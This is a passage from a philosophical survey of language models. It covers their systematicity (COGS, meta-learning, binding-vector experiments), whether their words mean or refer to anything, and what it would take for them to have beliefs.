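3. The only good explanation is that thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
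4. If a network has no such parts, it does not explain systematicity.
5. If a network does have them, it merely implements a symbolic system, and the symbolic system does the explaining.
6. Either way, neural networks offer no rival explanation of human thought.

A symbolic system might store the thought that Jerry loves Paul as LOVES(Jerry, Paul). This requires it to store each symbol and put the symbols in order, so it can also store LOVES(Paul, Jerry). A network might instead use one pattern of activity for the whole thought, with no part that stands for Jerry. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede that someone could build a symbolic system with a rule that "Jerry" may only come first. But the rule would be an extra complication, so symbolic systems are systematic at least by default.

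People disagree about what the fourth premise implies. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) treats this side of the dilemma as a prediction that networks will fail at tasks that require new combinations. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Suppose a language has only four sentences, formed by putting either of two names before and after one verb. A speaker could memorize the four sentences, but that would not explain why every speaker has exactly these four and never just three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise separates systematic behaviour from systematic representations. On this reading, good test results can't meet the challenge on their own, although bad ones would mean there was no systematic behaviour to explain.

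### New words and new structures

As in the experiments on grammar, researchers test for systematic behaviour by training models on restricted text and testing them on combinations that it leaves out. A widely used collection for this purpose is COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020. The model has to turn English sentences into logical formulas. For example, "Paula painted a cake" becomes

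paint.agent(x1, Paula) AND paint.theme(x1, x3) AND cake(x3)

This means that Paula performed an act of painting, x1, and that the thing she painted, x3, was a cake. The numbers are the positions of "painted" and "cake" in the sentence, counting from zero.

Eighteen of the 21 types of test measure lexical generalisation, combining familiar words and structures in ways the model has not seen. For example, "hedgehog" might occur only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three types test structural generalisation, which requires new structures. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and only as subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest clauses or prepositional phrases more deeply than any training sentence.

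Yao and Koller compared two pretrained language models, BART and T5, with two parsers that have built-in tree structures (*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, 2022). The table shows the percentage of formulas each system got exactly right.

| Model | New words in old structures | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
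| BART | 91 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| T5 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| LeAR (parser) | 99 | 93 | 100 | 99 |
| AM parser | 100 | 78 | 100 | 99 |

T5 scored 83 per cent overall despite these failures, because most of the tests are lexical. The sentences with modified subjects are no longer than those in training, so length can't explain the scores of zero on them. Probes could read sentence structure from BART's activations, but the part of the network that writes the formula did not use this information to handle new structures.

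Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) showed in *ReCOGS* that the notation caused some of the failures. COGS marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the expected formula, even though renumbering the variables consistently would not change the formula's meaning. Deleting the letter x and the underscore that COGS puts before each number raised a small transformer's accuracy from 62 to 81 per cent on one of the lexical tests. Deeply nested sentences are also long, so their formulas contain numbers that never appeared in training. Wu and colleagues made longer training examples, without deeper nesting, by joining existing sentences and renumbering the variables. Networks trained with these examples did better on nested sentences than any published system of the same general kind.

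Subjects with modifiers remained harder. Moving some objects to the front of the sentence and inserting "um" in places, which shifts the numbers, raised the transformer's accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent. Accuracy reached 83 per cent when the training text also included sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", but those sentences showed the network subjects with modifiers, though not prepositional ones. Accuracy was only 25 per cent when the formulas used a separate label for the new kind of modifier.

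Wu and colleagues then built a revised collection, ReCOGS, which uses random variable numbers and accepts any consistent renumbering. On this version, the transformer got 4.5 per cent of the modified subjects right. The notation therefore accounts for much of the failure on nesting but only part of the failure on modified subjects. The test of modified subjects may also be unfair, because a learner that sees phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects could reasonably conclude that such phrases can only be objects, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently.

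Combining familiar parts is even harder when the parts interfere with one another. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) gave transformers two boards of 36 digits and asked them to turn one into the other through a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block. The largest network solved 80 per cent of new random problems, but only 55 per cent of problems designed so that moves often cancelled each other's effects. The gap remained even when the solutions were no longer than those in training.

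These problems also require search, and someone who knows how every chess piece moves can still miss a checkmate. When Qi and colleagues supplied every move except the last, the network did about as well as it did on the random problems, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the combination. The largest network had only 88 million weights, so we can't infer much from this result about current commercial models.

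### Learning from many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a different kind of training, called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented language. The input contained example instructions with their answers, followed by a new instruction. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so the network had to infer each new language from the examples in the input.

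In the language used to compare the network with people, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. The word "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one first applies "blicket", which turns "wif blicket dax" into green, red, green. "Kiki" then moves the blue from "lug" to the front, giving blue, green, red, green.

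Twenty-five people gave the right answer 81 per cent of the time overall, and 73 per cent when the answer was longer than any in the examples. The network scored 82 per cent overall and 78 per cent on the longer answers when the researchers drew its answers at random according to its probabilities. When they took its most probable answers, it scored 100 per cent overall. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, such as giving one colour for each word. But Lake and Baroni had included typical human mistakes in its training, at about the rate people made them, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the network and people work alike. A version of the method made errors on under 1 per cent of the lexical tests in COGS, but got every structural test wrong.

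Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the success was fragile. They examined a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They made up 100 new instructions for the same kind of language and tried each with every assignment of colours to words. The network was always right on 51 of the instructions and always wrong on 25. On one instruction, it was right 62 per cent of the time when the colour it had seen only on its own was green, and 16 per cent when that colour was yellow.

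It could learn a word for repeating something a specific number of times from two to eight, but not once or nine times. The failure at nine could be another problem with length, since the network had never trained on answers with more than eight colours, but that would not explain the failure at one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it did not reliably learn to repeat something four times either.

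In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network. In 179 of them, the combination of rules had already occurred in training, apart from the choice of words and colours. On the worst of these languages the network scored only 41 per cent, largely because it treated the word for "twice" as "three times".

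The model's failures seem unlike ordinary human mistakes, which people can make even when their underlying competence is systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new instructions to people, but it would be surprising if people did much worse with yellow, or could learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times". The version they tested was also supposed to follow the rules without human biases, so human error is a poor defence of its mistakes. Lake and Baroni themselves say that the method works only when a new task resembles the training tasks. Their study shows that practice can make an ordinary transformer much more systematic, but only within a narrow range.

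GPT-4, which had no special training of this kind, scored 58 per cent on their task in 2023. That result is weak evidence about models that can reason at length before answering.

### Binding vectors

Suppose a model processes a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To output Bob's location correctly, it has to connect Bob to Thailand rather than France. A record of which names and countries occurred would not be enough. Connecting the right things to each other is called binding.

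Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. They proposed that the model adds a kind of tag, a binding vector, to the activations for each person and country:

Alice: vector for Alice + p₁

France: vector for France + c₁

Bob: vector for Bob + p₂

Thailand: vector for Thailand + c₂

The tags p₁ and c₁ are different vectors, but the model treats them as a pair. When asked about Bob, it selects the country whose tag is paired with p₂.

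To test this, they estimated the difference c₂ − c₁ by averaging over many passages. They added it to the activation for France and subtracted it from the activation for Thailand, which should make the model place Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok. The share of answers that matched the original text fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. When they also swapped the tags of the two people, the share rose to at least 97 per cent. This second result is especially convincing because two interventions that only damaged the activations would be unlikely to cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

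The tags also work across topics. In a task with three people and three countries, the model answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly using binding vectors from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88 per cent using vectors from the original task. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they examined, though at least one question-answering task relied on a different one.

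Binding vectors help explain a kind of systematicity. The same tags work for any names and countries, so a model that can connect Alice with France and Bob with Thailand can also connect Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. This isn't quite the same as being able to represent both "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry", because matching tags show that two things belong together but not which one loves the other.

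### Following a chain of variables

Computer programs offer a stricter test of binding, because a variable can stand for a number or for another variable. Here is a short program:

b = 8

k = 3

q = b

z = q

We can find the value of z by starting at the last line, which leads to q and then to b, which is 8. The line about k doesn't affect the answer. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 38 million weights on 450,000 programs of this kind. Each program had 17 lines, including the final question, and the answer was between one and four steps away.

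The network learned in three stages. In the first 800 training steps, it learned little more than that the answer is a number, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent as it learned to give the number on the first or second line, which often works because long chains tend to start near the top. After about 34,000 steps, accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9 per cent, whichever line the answer was on.

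To see how the trained network did this, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain and copied activations from the changed program into the original. In the example, the 8 affects the answer first through its own position, then through the "b" in "q = b", then through the "q" in "z = q", and finally through the question. Each line takes its value from the line it refers to. One attention head helped with the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning each step separately. Values and variable names occupied different parts of the activation. Swapping only the value part changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87 per cent of the time.

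The network never dropped its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it usually still took the number directly from there, and it used the general method only when the shortcut would fail. In four-step chains, the researchers could trace the number only partway. They also did not test chains longer than those in training, so the experiment is better evidence of systematicity than of productivity.

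### What remains of the dilemma

These mechanisms counter the claim that a neural network cannot be systematic, and they partly provide the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. The chain-following network can handle new arrangements of letters and numbers because its attention heads pass along whatever value they find. This explanation refers to parts and their arrangement.

This result does not show that networks must be systematic, because the same network spent thousands of training steps getting programs right mainly when the answer was near the top of the program. It became systematic because shortcuts were not enough for the programs it trained on. Whether this explanation is good enough depends on where human systematicity comes from. If people learn to be systematic, a theory of training is the right kind of explanation, but if systematicity is built into the mind, the comparison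 with networks is much less helpful. Woydt and colleagues add that a single systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. Lake and Baroni's method does not yet reliably produce them.

Stronger evidence for such mechanisms makes the other side of the dilemma more pressing. A network that stores names and values separately and follows references between them arguably implements a small symbolic system. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks could do this, but thought it would make the details of the network irrelevant to psychology. The details are still relevant, though, if they help explain behaviour that the symbolic description leaves out. Feng and Steinhardt found that when two binding vectors are close together, the model confuses the pairs and its accuracy falls towards chance. A purely symbolic description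 would not predict this gradual confusion, because two symbols are either the same or different. It would also leave out the shortcut that the chain-following network uses for the first line.

Paul Smolensky took a similar position in the original debate. He accepted that a theory of the mind based on networks has to explain systematicity, and proposed networks that combine a vector for each role, such as the lover, with a vector for whoever fills it. Such a network has something like the parts of a thought without storing them as separate symbols. Binding vectors are similar but simpler, and they emerged in training without anyone designing them.

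According to the language of thought hypothesis, much of thinking uses internal representations that resemble sentences, with a grammar and compositional meanings. Millière and Buckner consider it an open question whether transformers have such representations. Pairing people with countries and following chains of variables would be only a small part of a language of thought. It would also have to distinguish who loves from who is loved, put one thought inside another, as in "Ann thinks that Jerry loves Paul", and support inferences that depend only on form, such as inferring A from "A and B" whatever A and B are. Researchers could look for a single internal operation that performs this inference across unrelated topics, and check whether it still works when "A and B" is itself part of a longer thought.

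## Whether a model's words mean or refer to anything

Suppose a language model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel proved this, not Giuseppe Peano, so the sentence seems false. But a sentence can be false only if it means something, and some linguists and philosophers think a model's sentences mean nothing until a person reads meaning into them.

What a word means can differ from what its producer means by it. If someone mixes up two logicians and says "Gödel" while trying to refer to Peano, the word still refers to Gödel. What an internal state is about is a separate question. Cells early in the visual system are plausibly about edges, though they produce no words, and a photocopier prints meaningful words without having any states about their subject. So experiments on a model's activations don't settle whether its words refer. Even if they do refer, the model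 may not mean anything by them.

### A dictionary, an octopus and a parrot

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have any meaning of their own. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to more words. This is the symbol grounding problem, and the argument behind it runs roughly like this:

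1. A system that receives only symbols can connect a symbol only with other symbols.
2. A symbol has a meaning of its own only if something connects it with what it stands for.
3. Connections among symbols never add up to a connection with anything else.
4. So the symbols in such a system have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

Harnad had in mind programs that follow explicit rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023) argue that language models face the same difficulty with vectors. Unlike most symbols, the vectors aren't arbitrary, because their similarities reflect how people use the words, but these similarities are still only relations between vectors.

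Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version for language models in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages along an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. The argument can be set out in five steps:

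1. Linguistic meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them.
2. What speakers intend to communicate is mostly about things outside language, such as coconuts.
3. The octopus observes only the signals.
4. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it.
5. So the octopus can't learn what the messages mean, and neither can a model trained only on text.

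Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their retelling the castaways may never notice the switch. This change doesn't refute the argument, which depends on what the octopus learned from and not on how well it answers, but the argument no longer predicts any failure we could look for.

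The fourth step is the most doubtful. Text depends in part on what it describes. For example, people usually report events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". Othello-GPT recovered the arrangement of the discs from lists of moves alone. A defender of the octopus argument can answer that recovering a structure doesn't settle what it is the structure of, since twelve points on a circle fit both the hours on a clock and the months of the year.

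Bender and Koller argued mainly that a model can't learn meanings. This doesn't show the stronger claim that a model's output is meaningless, because a photocopier hasn't learned any meanings and its copies are still meaningful.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 to say that a language model joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without regard to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. Lisa Miracchi Titus argued similarly in 2024 that sensitivity to statistics explains models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. The two can overlap, because a network can become sensitive to a text's statistics by tracking what the text describes. Even if Titus is right, a model's words might have a meaning that the model doesn't grasp.

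### Inheriting a name

Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view in the 1970s, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use it in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* to answer the grounding problem.

Their main example is Luke, who knows of Peano only from one sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke then texts a friend the same claim. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet his message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the marks would refer to nobody. Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back, through many others, to Peano.

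Putnam made a similar point about the word "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Their words would still have referred to different liquids, because speakers on each planet had been using the word for the liquid around them. Putnam also observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech can refer to elms, since they use "elm" for whatever experts call an elm.

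On this account, the dictionary and octopus arguments leave out the history of the symbols a model is trained on. The name in Luke's sentence has a history that can connect it with Peano, whether or not the model has any access to that history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, concludes that a system's internal computation is the wrong place to look for the reference of "Paris".

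Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, not on whether it has ever seen or tasted anything. They don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer. They compare a model with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that displays text and sends the messages he thinks of. If Izzy came to write fluently, most people would accept that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. That seems right, but Izzy is also a person who writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably wants to get out. This may be part of why we are willing to count him as a speaker, and to that extent the comparison with a model is weaker.

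Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the argument covers only a narrow class of words. A chain of use might lead back to Peano or to water, but it is hard to say what a chain for "democracy" would lead back to. The word "here" refers to the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a model is. They also reject the idea that words themselves refer. In their view, people refer by using words, so neither a model nor the words it produces can refer.

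They nevertheless see why it matters whether the words refer. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, we couldn't say that the biography got Peano's life wrong, only that various readers' interpretations of it were wrong. This is a good practical reason to want an account on which the words refer, though it isn't evidence that any such account is true.

They also object that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and that fragments like these don't have the histories that words have. This objection is less convincing, because Luke's phone also breaks his message into codes for single characters, and the message that arrives still contains the name "Peano".

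### Whether inheriting a name takes an intention

Kripke's account had a further condition. People who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as those they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when calling the aardvark in. Gary Ostertag uses this condition against the externalist defence of language models:

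1. Speakers inherit a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as others do.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So they don't inherit the reference of the names they produce.

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a demanding intention, to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, from an undemanding, implicit intention to go along with the community's use. Luke's case shows that reference doesn't need the demanding one, because his beliefs fit Gödel but he refers to someone else. Small children have the undemanding one, although they couldn't explain what a community of speakers is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have it.

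*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that when externalists show that reference doesn't require knowledge, they haven't yet shown that it doesn't require an intention, because someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature.

Millière and Buckner describe two replies from 2025 that reject the first premise. Koch argues that the purpose of the intention is to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that a language model's design does the same job, because training makes the model reproduce existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. She appeals to children and to cases of involuntary reference, such as when someone blurts out a former partner's name by mistake but still names that person.

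Pepp's cases show that a speaker doesn't need an intention on every occasion. They are weaker evidence that a name can refer when its user has never had any intentions, since children and people who blurt out names do have intentions. Koch's reply seems stronger because it also explains the aardvark case. If a user mentions an aardvark called Napoleon, a model will normally go on using the name for the animal, as people do in the text it learned from. We can explain how it keeps the two uses apart without assuming that it intends anything. Emma Borg defends a similar position, also in 2025. She argues that a model's sentences get their ordinary meaning through deference to the linguistic community, though the model has no original thoughts to express.

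### The library view

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this comparison into what they call bibliotechnism, a theory of what a model's words mean.

Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word in the manuscript has basic reference. The same word in a printed copy has derivative reference, because a chain of copying connects it to the manuscript. The word on a photocopy of that page would also have derivative reference, even if a broken machine made the copy by accident. On their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. So if models are like libraries, any meaning their words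 have must be derivative.

But models write sentences that nobody wrote before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem through simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from a body of text. It copies each word, so each word refers. It may by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but Lederman and Mahowald judge the string as a whole to be meaningless, because the program copied no structure connecting the words. The second program replaces the name in an existing sentence with another name from its data, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, although perhaps nobody had ever thought it, because the program preserves the structure of the original sentence.

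A model that preserved only grammar would not be good enough. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that the model has to preserve intelligibility, and they offer a rough test with two parts:

- Given intelligible text, does the model reliably produce intelligible text?
- Given gibberish, would it produce gibberish?

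Language models pass both parts. A program that picks each word based only on the word before it is a borderline case. It can write "Shakespeare wrote plays", but it connects "Shakespeare" with "plays" only through the verb between them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that comparing a model to a photocopier tells us much about new sentences, since no person ever meant what those sentences mean. Compositionality helps Lederman and Mahowald's library view answer this doubt, because a new sentence can inherit its words and the way they combine from human text without inheriting its meaning from any single person. The intelligibility of such sentences then shows that the model combines words as English speakers do. The library view has the advantage of not requiring the model to understand anything, so it allows that a model trained only to predict text already produces meaningful sentences.

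### Names that a model makes up

New names are harder to explain on the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used the name for him before, so the model can't have inherited this reference.

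In Lederman and Mahowald's other case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters (ASCII art), names parts of it, and then describes the picture using those names. Even the things these names refer to didn't exist until the model made them. Lederman and Mahowald didn't run this test, but they expected models to pass it and asked what would follow.

If the new names refer but the model has no intentions, their reference must come from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities.

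| Possible source of the reference | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who gave feedback in post-training | A base model could probably invent names too |
| The developers, who built the model to produce meaningful text | If another team built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, its new names would refer equally well |
| The user, who wants the new name to refer to somebody | A program that generates prompts at random could produce the same request by chance |
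| The reader, who understands the name | A reader can also understand words that the wind has written in the sand |

They find the last of these the most promising. Cappelen and Dever defend a version of it, on which we should assign the meanings that would give readers the most knowledge. This rules out meaning in marks made by the wind, because random marks give no knowledge. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only before wet nights. The croak would give people knowledge about the weather, but it still wouldn't be an English word.

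Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model may intend "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists hold that a system has an intention if ascribing it best explains what the system does. This intention would explain both the story and the answers the model would give to further questions about Marion. On that theory, the new names are evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. People who reject interpretationism will be less persuaded. Pepp suggests something more modest, a basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which might come before any beliefs or intentions. One could also keep the library view by denying that invented names refer, but that would mean treating apparently meaningful text as meaningless.

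Arguably, a new name could instead get its reference from a description. If a model writes "call the left tower Bim", the description already picks out the tower, and every word in it has an inherited meaning. English speakers have a convention that a name introduced this way refers to whatever fits the description. The model would then only need to follow this convention, and something like the binding vectors that Feng and Steinhardt found could keep the name attached to the right item. This account works well for the picture but less well for Marion Starlight, because the model never states who she is supposed to be. If the description were made up of the "true facts", and most of them turned out to fit Danton, it would pick out Danton. Yet we might still want to say that the model had made mistakes about Robespierre, especially if it gave his name when asked.

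### Meaning as a place in a network

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill gave a different answer to the grounding problem, denying that meaning is mainly a matter of reference. "Justice" has no object to point to, and no perpetual motion machine exists, yet we understand both expressions. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and text is full of evidence about these relations. They therefore reject Harnad's second premise, that a symbol needs a connection with what it stands for.

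The view is a form of conceptual-role semantics, which fits some words very well. Anyone who infers "A" and "B" from "A and B", and the other way round, arguably knows everything about what "and" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model could learn the meaning of such logical words from text alone, but they think these words are special because they don't stand for things.

For other words, the view has several difficulties:

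- **Holism.** If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, then any change to the network changes every meaning. Someone who learns that whales are mammals would mean something different by "whale" afterwards, and perhaps by "sea" too. Two models trained on slightly different text would never mean the same thing by any word.
- **Truth conditions.** "Water is wet" is true only if a certain liquid is wet. On Twin Earth, speakers draw the same inferences with "water" and talk about another liquid, so the inferences don't determine which liquid has to be wet.
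- **Statistics and inference.** "Salt" often occurs near "pepper", but nothing about pepper follows from a statement about salt. An inference can also be correct or incorrect, whereas a correlation is only strong or weak.

Experiments can partly address the last difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by William Merrill and colleagues, who found that models can learn from patterns of co-occurrence which sentences follow from which. So the statistics of text carry information about inference. It is harder to say whether a model that uses this information is inferring or only imitating people who do. Training on checkable answers slightly strengthens the case that it is inferring, because it gives the model a standard by which some conclusions are wrong no matter how often people write them.

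Ned Block, who developed one of the main versions of conceptual-role semantics, also included links to perception and action in a concept's role. A model trained only on text has neither in any ordinary sense. Block was also unsure whether a conceptual role is a meaning or only one of the things that determine it. Piantadosi and Hill's reply therefore shows how a model could have a good part of what we mean by knowing a word, but not how its words could refer to anything.

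### Giving internal states a job in the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to ground the model's internal states and then derive the meaning of its words from those states. They mean referential grounding, which connects a representation with what it is about. Researchers also use "grounding" for links between words and perceptions, other words, stored facts or a shared understanding in conversation, all of which connect one representation with another.

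They combine two conditions from theories of content. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have the function of carrying that information. The first condition is easy to meet, because text written by people who deal with the world carries information about it. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium likewise depend on what others have told them.

The second condition is harder to meet. A prediction in pretraining succeeds if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true, so the obvious function of a model's states is to track text. Patrick Butlin raised this doubt in 2021 and concluded that externalism allows the words of chatbots to refer, but not those of a system that only models language.

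Post-training may give a model's internal states the missing function of tracking the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank pairs of replies solely by which is truer. Direct preference optimisation then makes the truer replies more probable. It keeps and strengthens internal states that help produce those replies by carrying information about the facts. This is how the states acquire their function, which they can have even if the model still makes mistakes.

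Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that post-training is a fairly marginal procedure, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they aren't trying to explain why models are impressive. A complicated machine can do remarkable things without having states about the world, which even a simple animal can have.

A more serious worry is that judges reward what they believe, so training could favor internal states that track popular opinion rather than the facts. In the second round of preference training for Apertus, the judge graded only helpfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that helpfulness also depends on the world, since wrong directions to the station don't help anyone get there. That is reasonable where someone finds out whether the advice worked, but a judge who only reads the reply doesn't. Tasks with checkable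 answers avoid the problem, but they are mostly in mathematics and programming.

More tentatively, they argue that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. Any one situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Othello-GPT is their main example. They expect this to happen only in limited areas, because ordinary text lacks the strict rules of a board game.

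Their account is historical, so it faces the Swampman problem, as other historical theories do. If a pretrained model acquired the weights of a post-trained one by chance, the states that owe their function to post-training would be about the world in the post-trained model but not in the other.

### Pictures and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Harnad had proposed connecting symbols with sensory representations, so that symbols would not be defined only by other symbols, as words are in a dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this links one representation to another without explaining how the sensory ones come to be about anything.

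If post-training for accuracy can ground a text-only model, then grounding doesn't require images. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images aren't sufficient either, using the example of CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking what is in the world. They seem to apply this standard unevenly. If predicting moves can give a network the function of tracking an Othello board, then matching captions to photographs could presumably give a network the function of tracking dogs.

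Their robot example is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps for a robot, but nobody trains the model further on whether the robot succeeds. The model's states have the same history as before, so connecting it to the robot doesn't change what they are about. RT-2, by contrast, learned from robotic actions aimed at particular goals, so states that helped it grasp a cup are plausibly about the cup.

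### Thinking only about words

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models think. The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang argue that if models do think, they can think only about words. Externalism about names does not refute this, since a model's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model had no thoughts about them.

The position has some appeal because a text-only model receives only text. When it writes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, perhaps it represents only that these words belong together. But what reaches a thinker doesn't generally limit what the thinker can think about. Only light travels from a distant coconut to someone's eye, but the person thinks about the coconut. Izzy receives only text, and it would be strange to say that he could wonder about the word "Peano" but never about Peano.

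Othello-GPT doesn't settle whether a model's states are about more than words, because a defender of the words-only view could say that its board is just a pattern in the legal sequences of moves. Williams's proposed test would be more informative, because it uses cases where the true capital differs from the pairing most common in text. A model whose states were only about words should follow the common pairing unless other text corrects it.

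## What it would take for a model to have beliefs

A model could have states about Warsaw itself, and not just the word "Warsaw", without believing that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. An atlas records that Warsaw is the capital, but it has no beliefs. To believe something is to take it to be true, and philosophers usually expect a belief to guide what the believer says and does, support further conclusions, and give way to strong evidence against it.

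Believing something also differs from saying it and from knowing it. Actors say things they don't believe, and most of our beliefs never come up in conversation. Someone can believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but nobody can know it, because only truths can be known. Even a true belief isn't knowledge if it's just a lucky guess.

People keep their beliefs while they are asleep. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers calls these stored beliefs dispositional and contrasts them with occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. In a language model, dispositional beliefs would be in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. This matters because the weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton:

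1. Someone has a belief only if they ought to change it when they meet strong evidence against it.
2. Nobody ought to do what they are unable to do.
3. A language model can't change its beliefs after training.
4. So a language model has no beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the third premise because a model can respond to corrections and examples within a conversation. They allow that it might therefore have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. Such beliefs would be short-lived, but people also forget things.

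### The main accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that a believer needs an internal state with the right content and the right role. A state about rain is a belief that it is raining only if it plays the role of a belief, such as leading someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. A state with the same content but a different role could be a hope or a fear. On this view, to show that a model believes it is raining, researchers would have to find a state with that content and show that it plays the role of a belief.

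Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, attribute beliefs and desires on the basis of behaviour. On their view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. For a model to have beliefs, its behaviour would have to be complex and stable enough that beliefs and desires were the best explanation of it. The model would not need any particular internal state.

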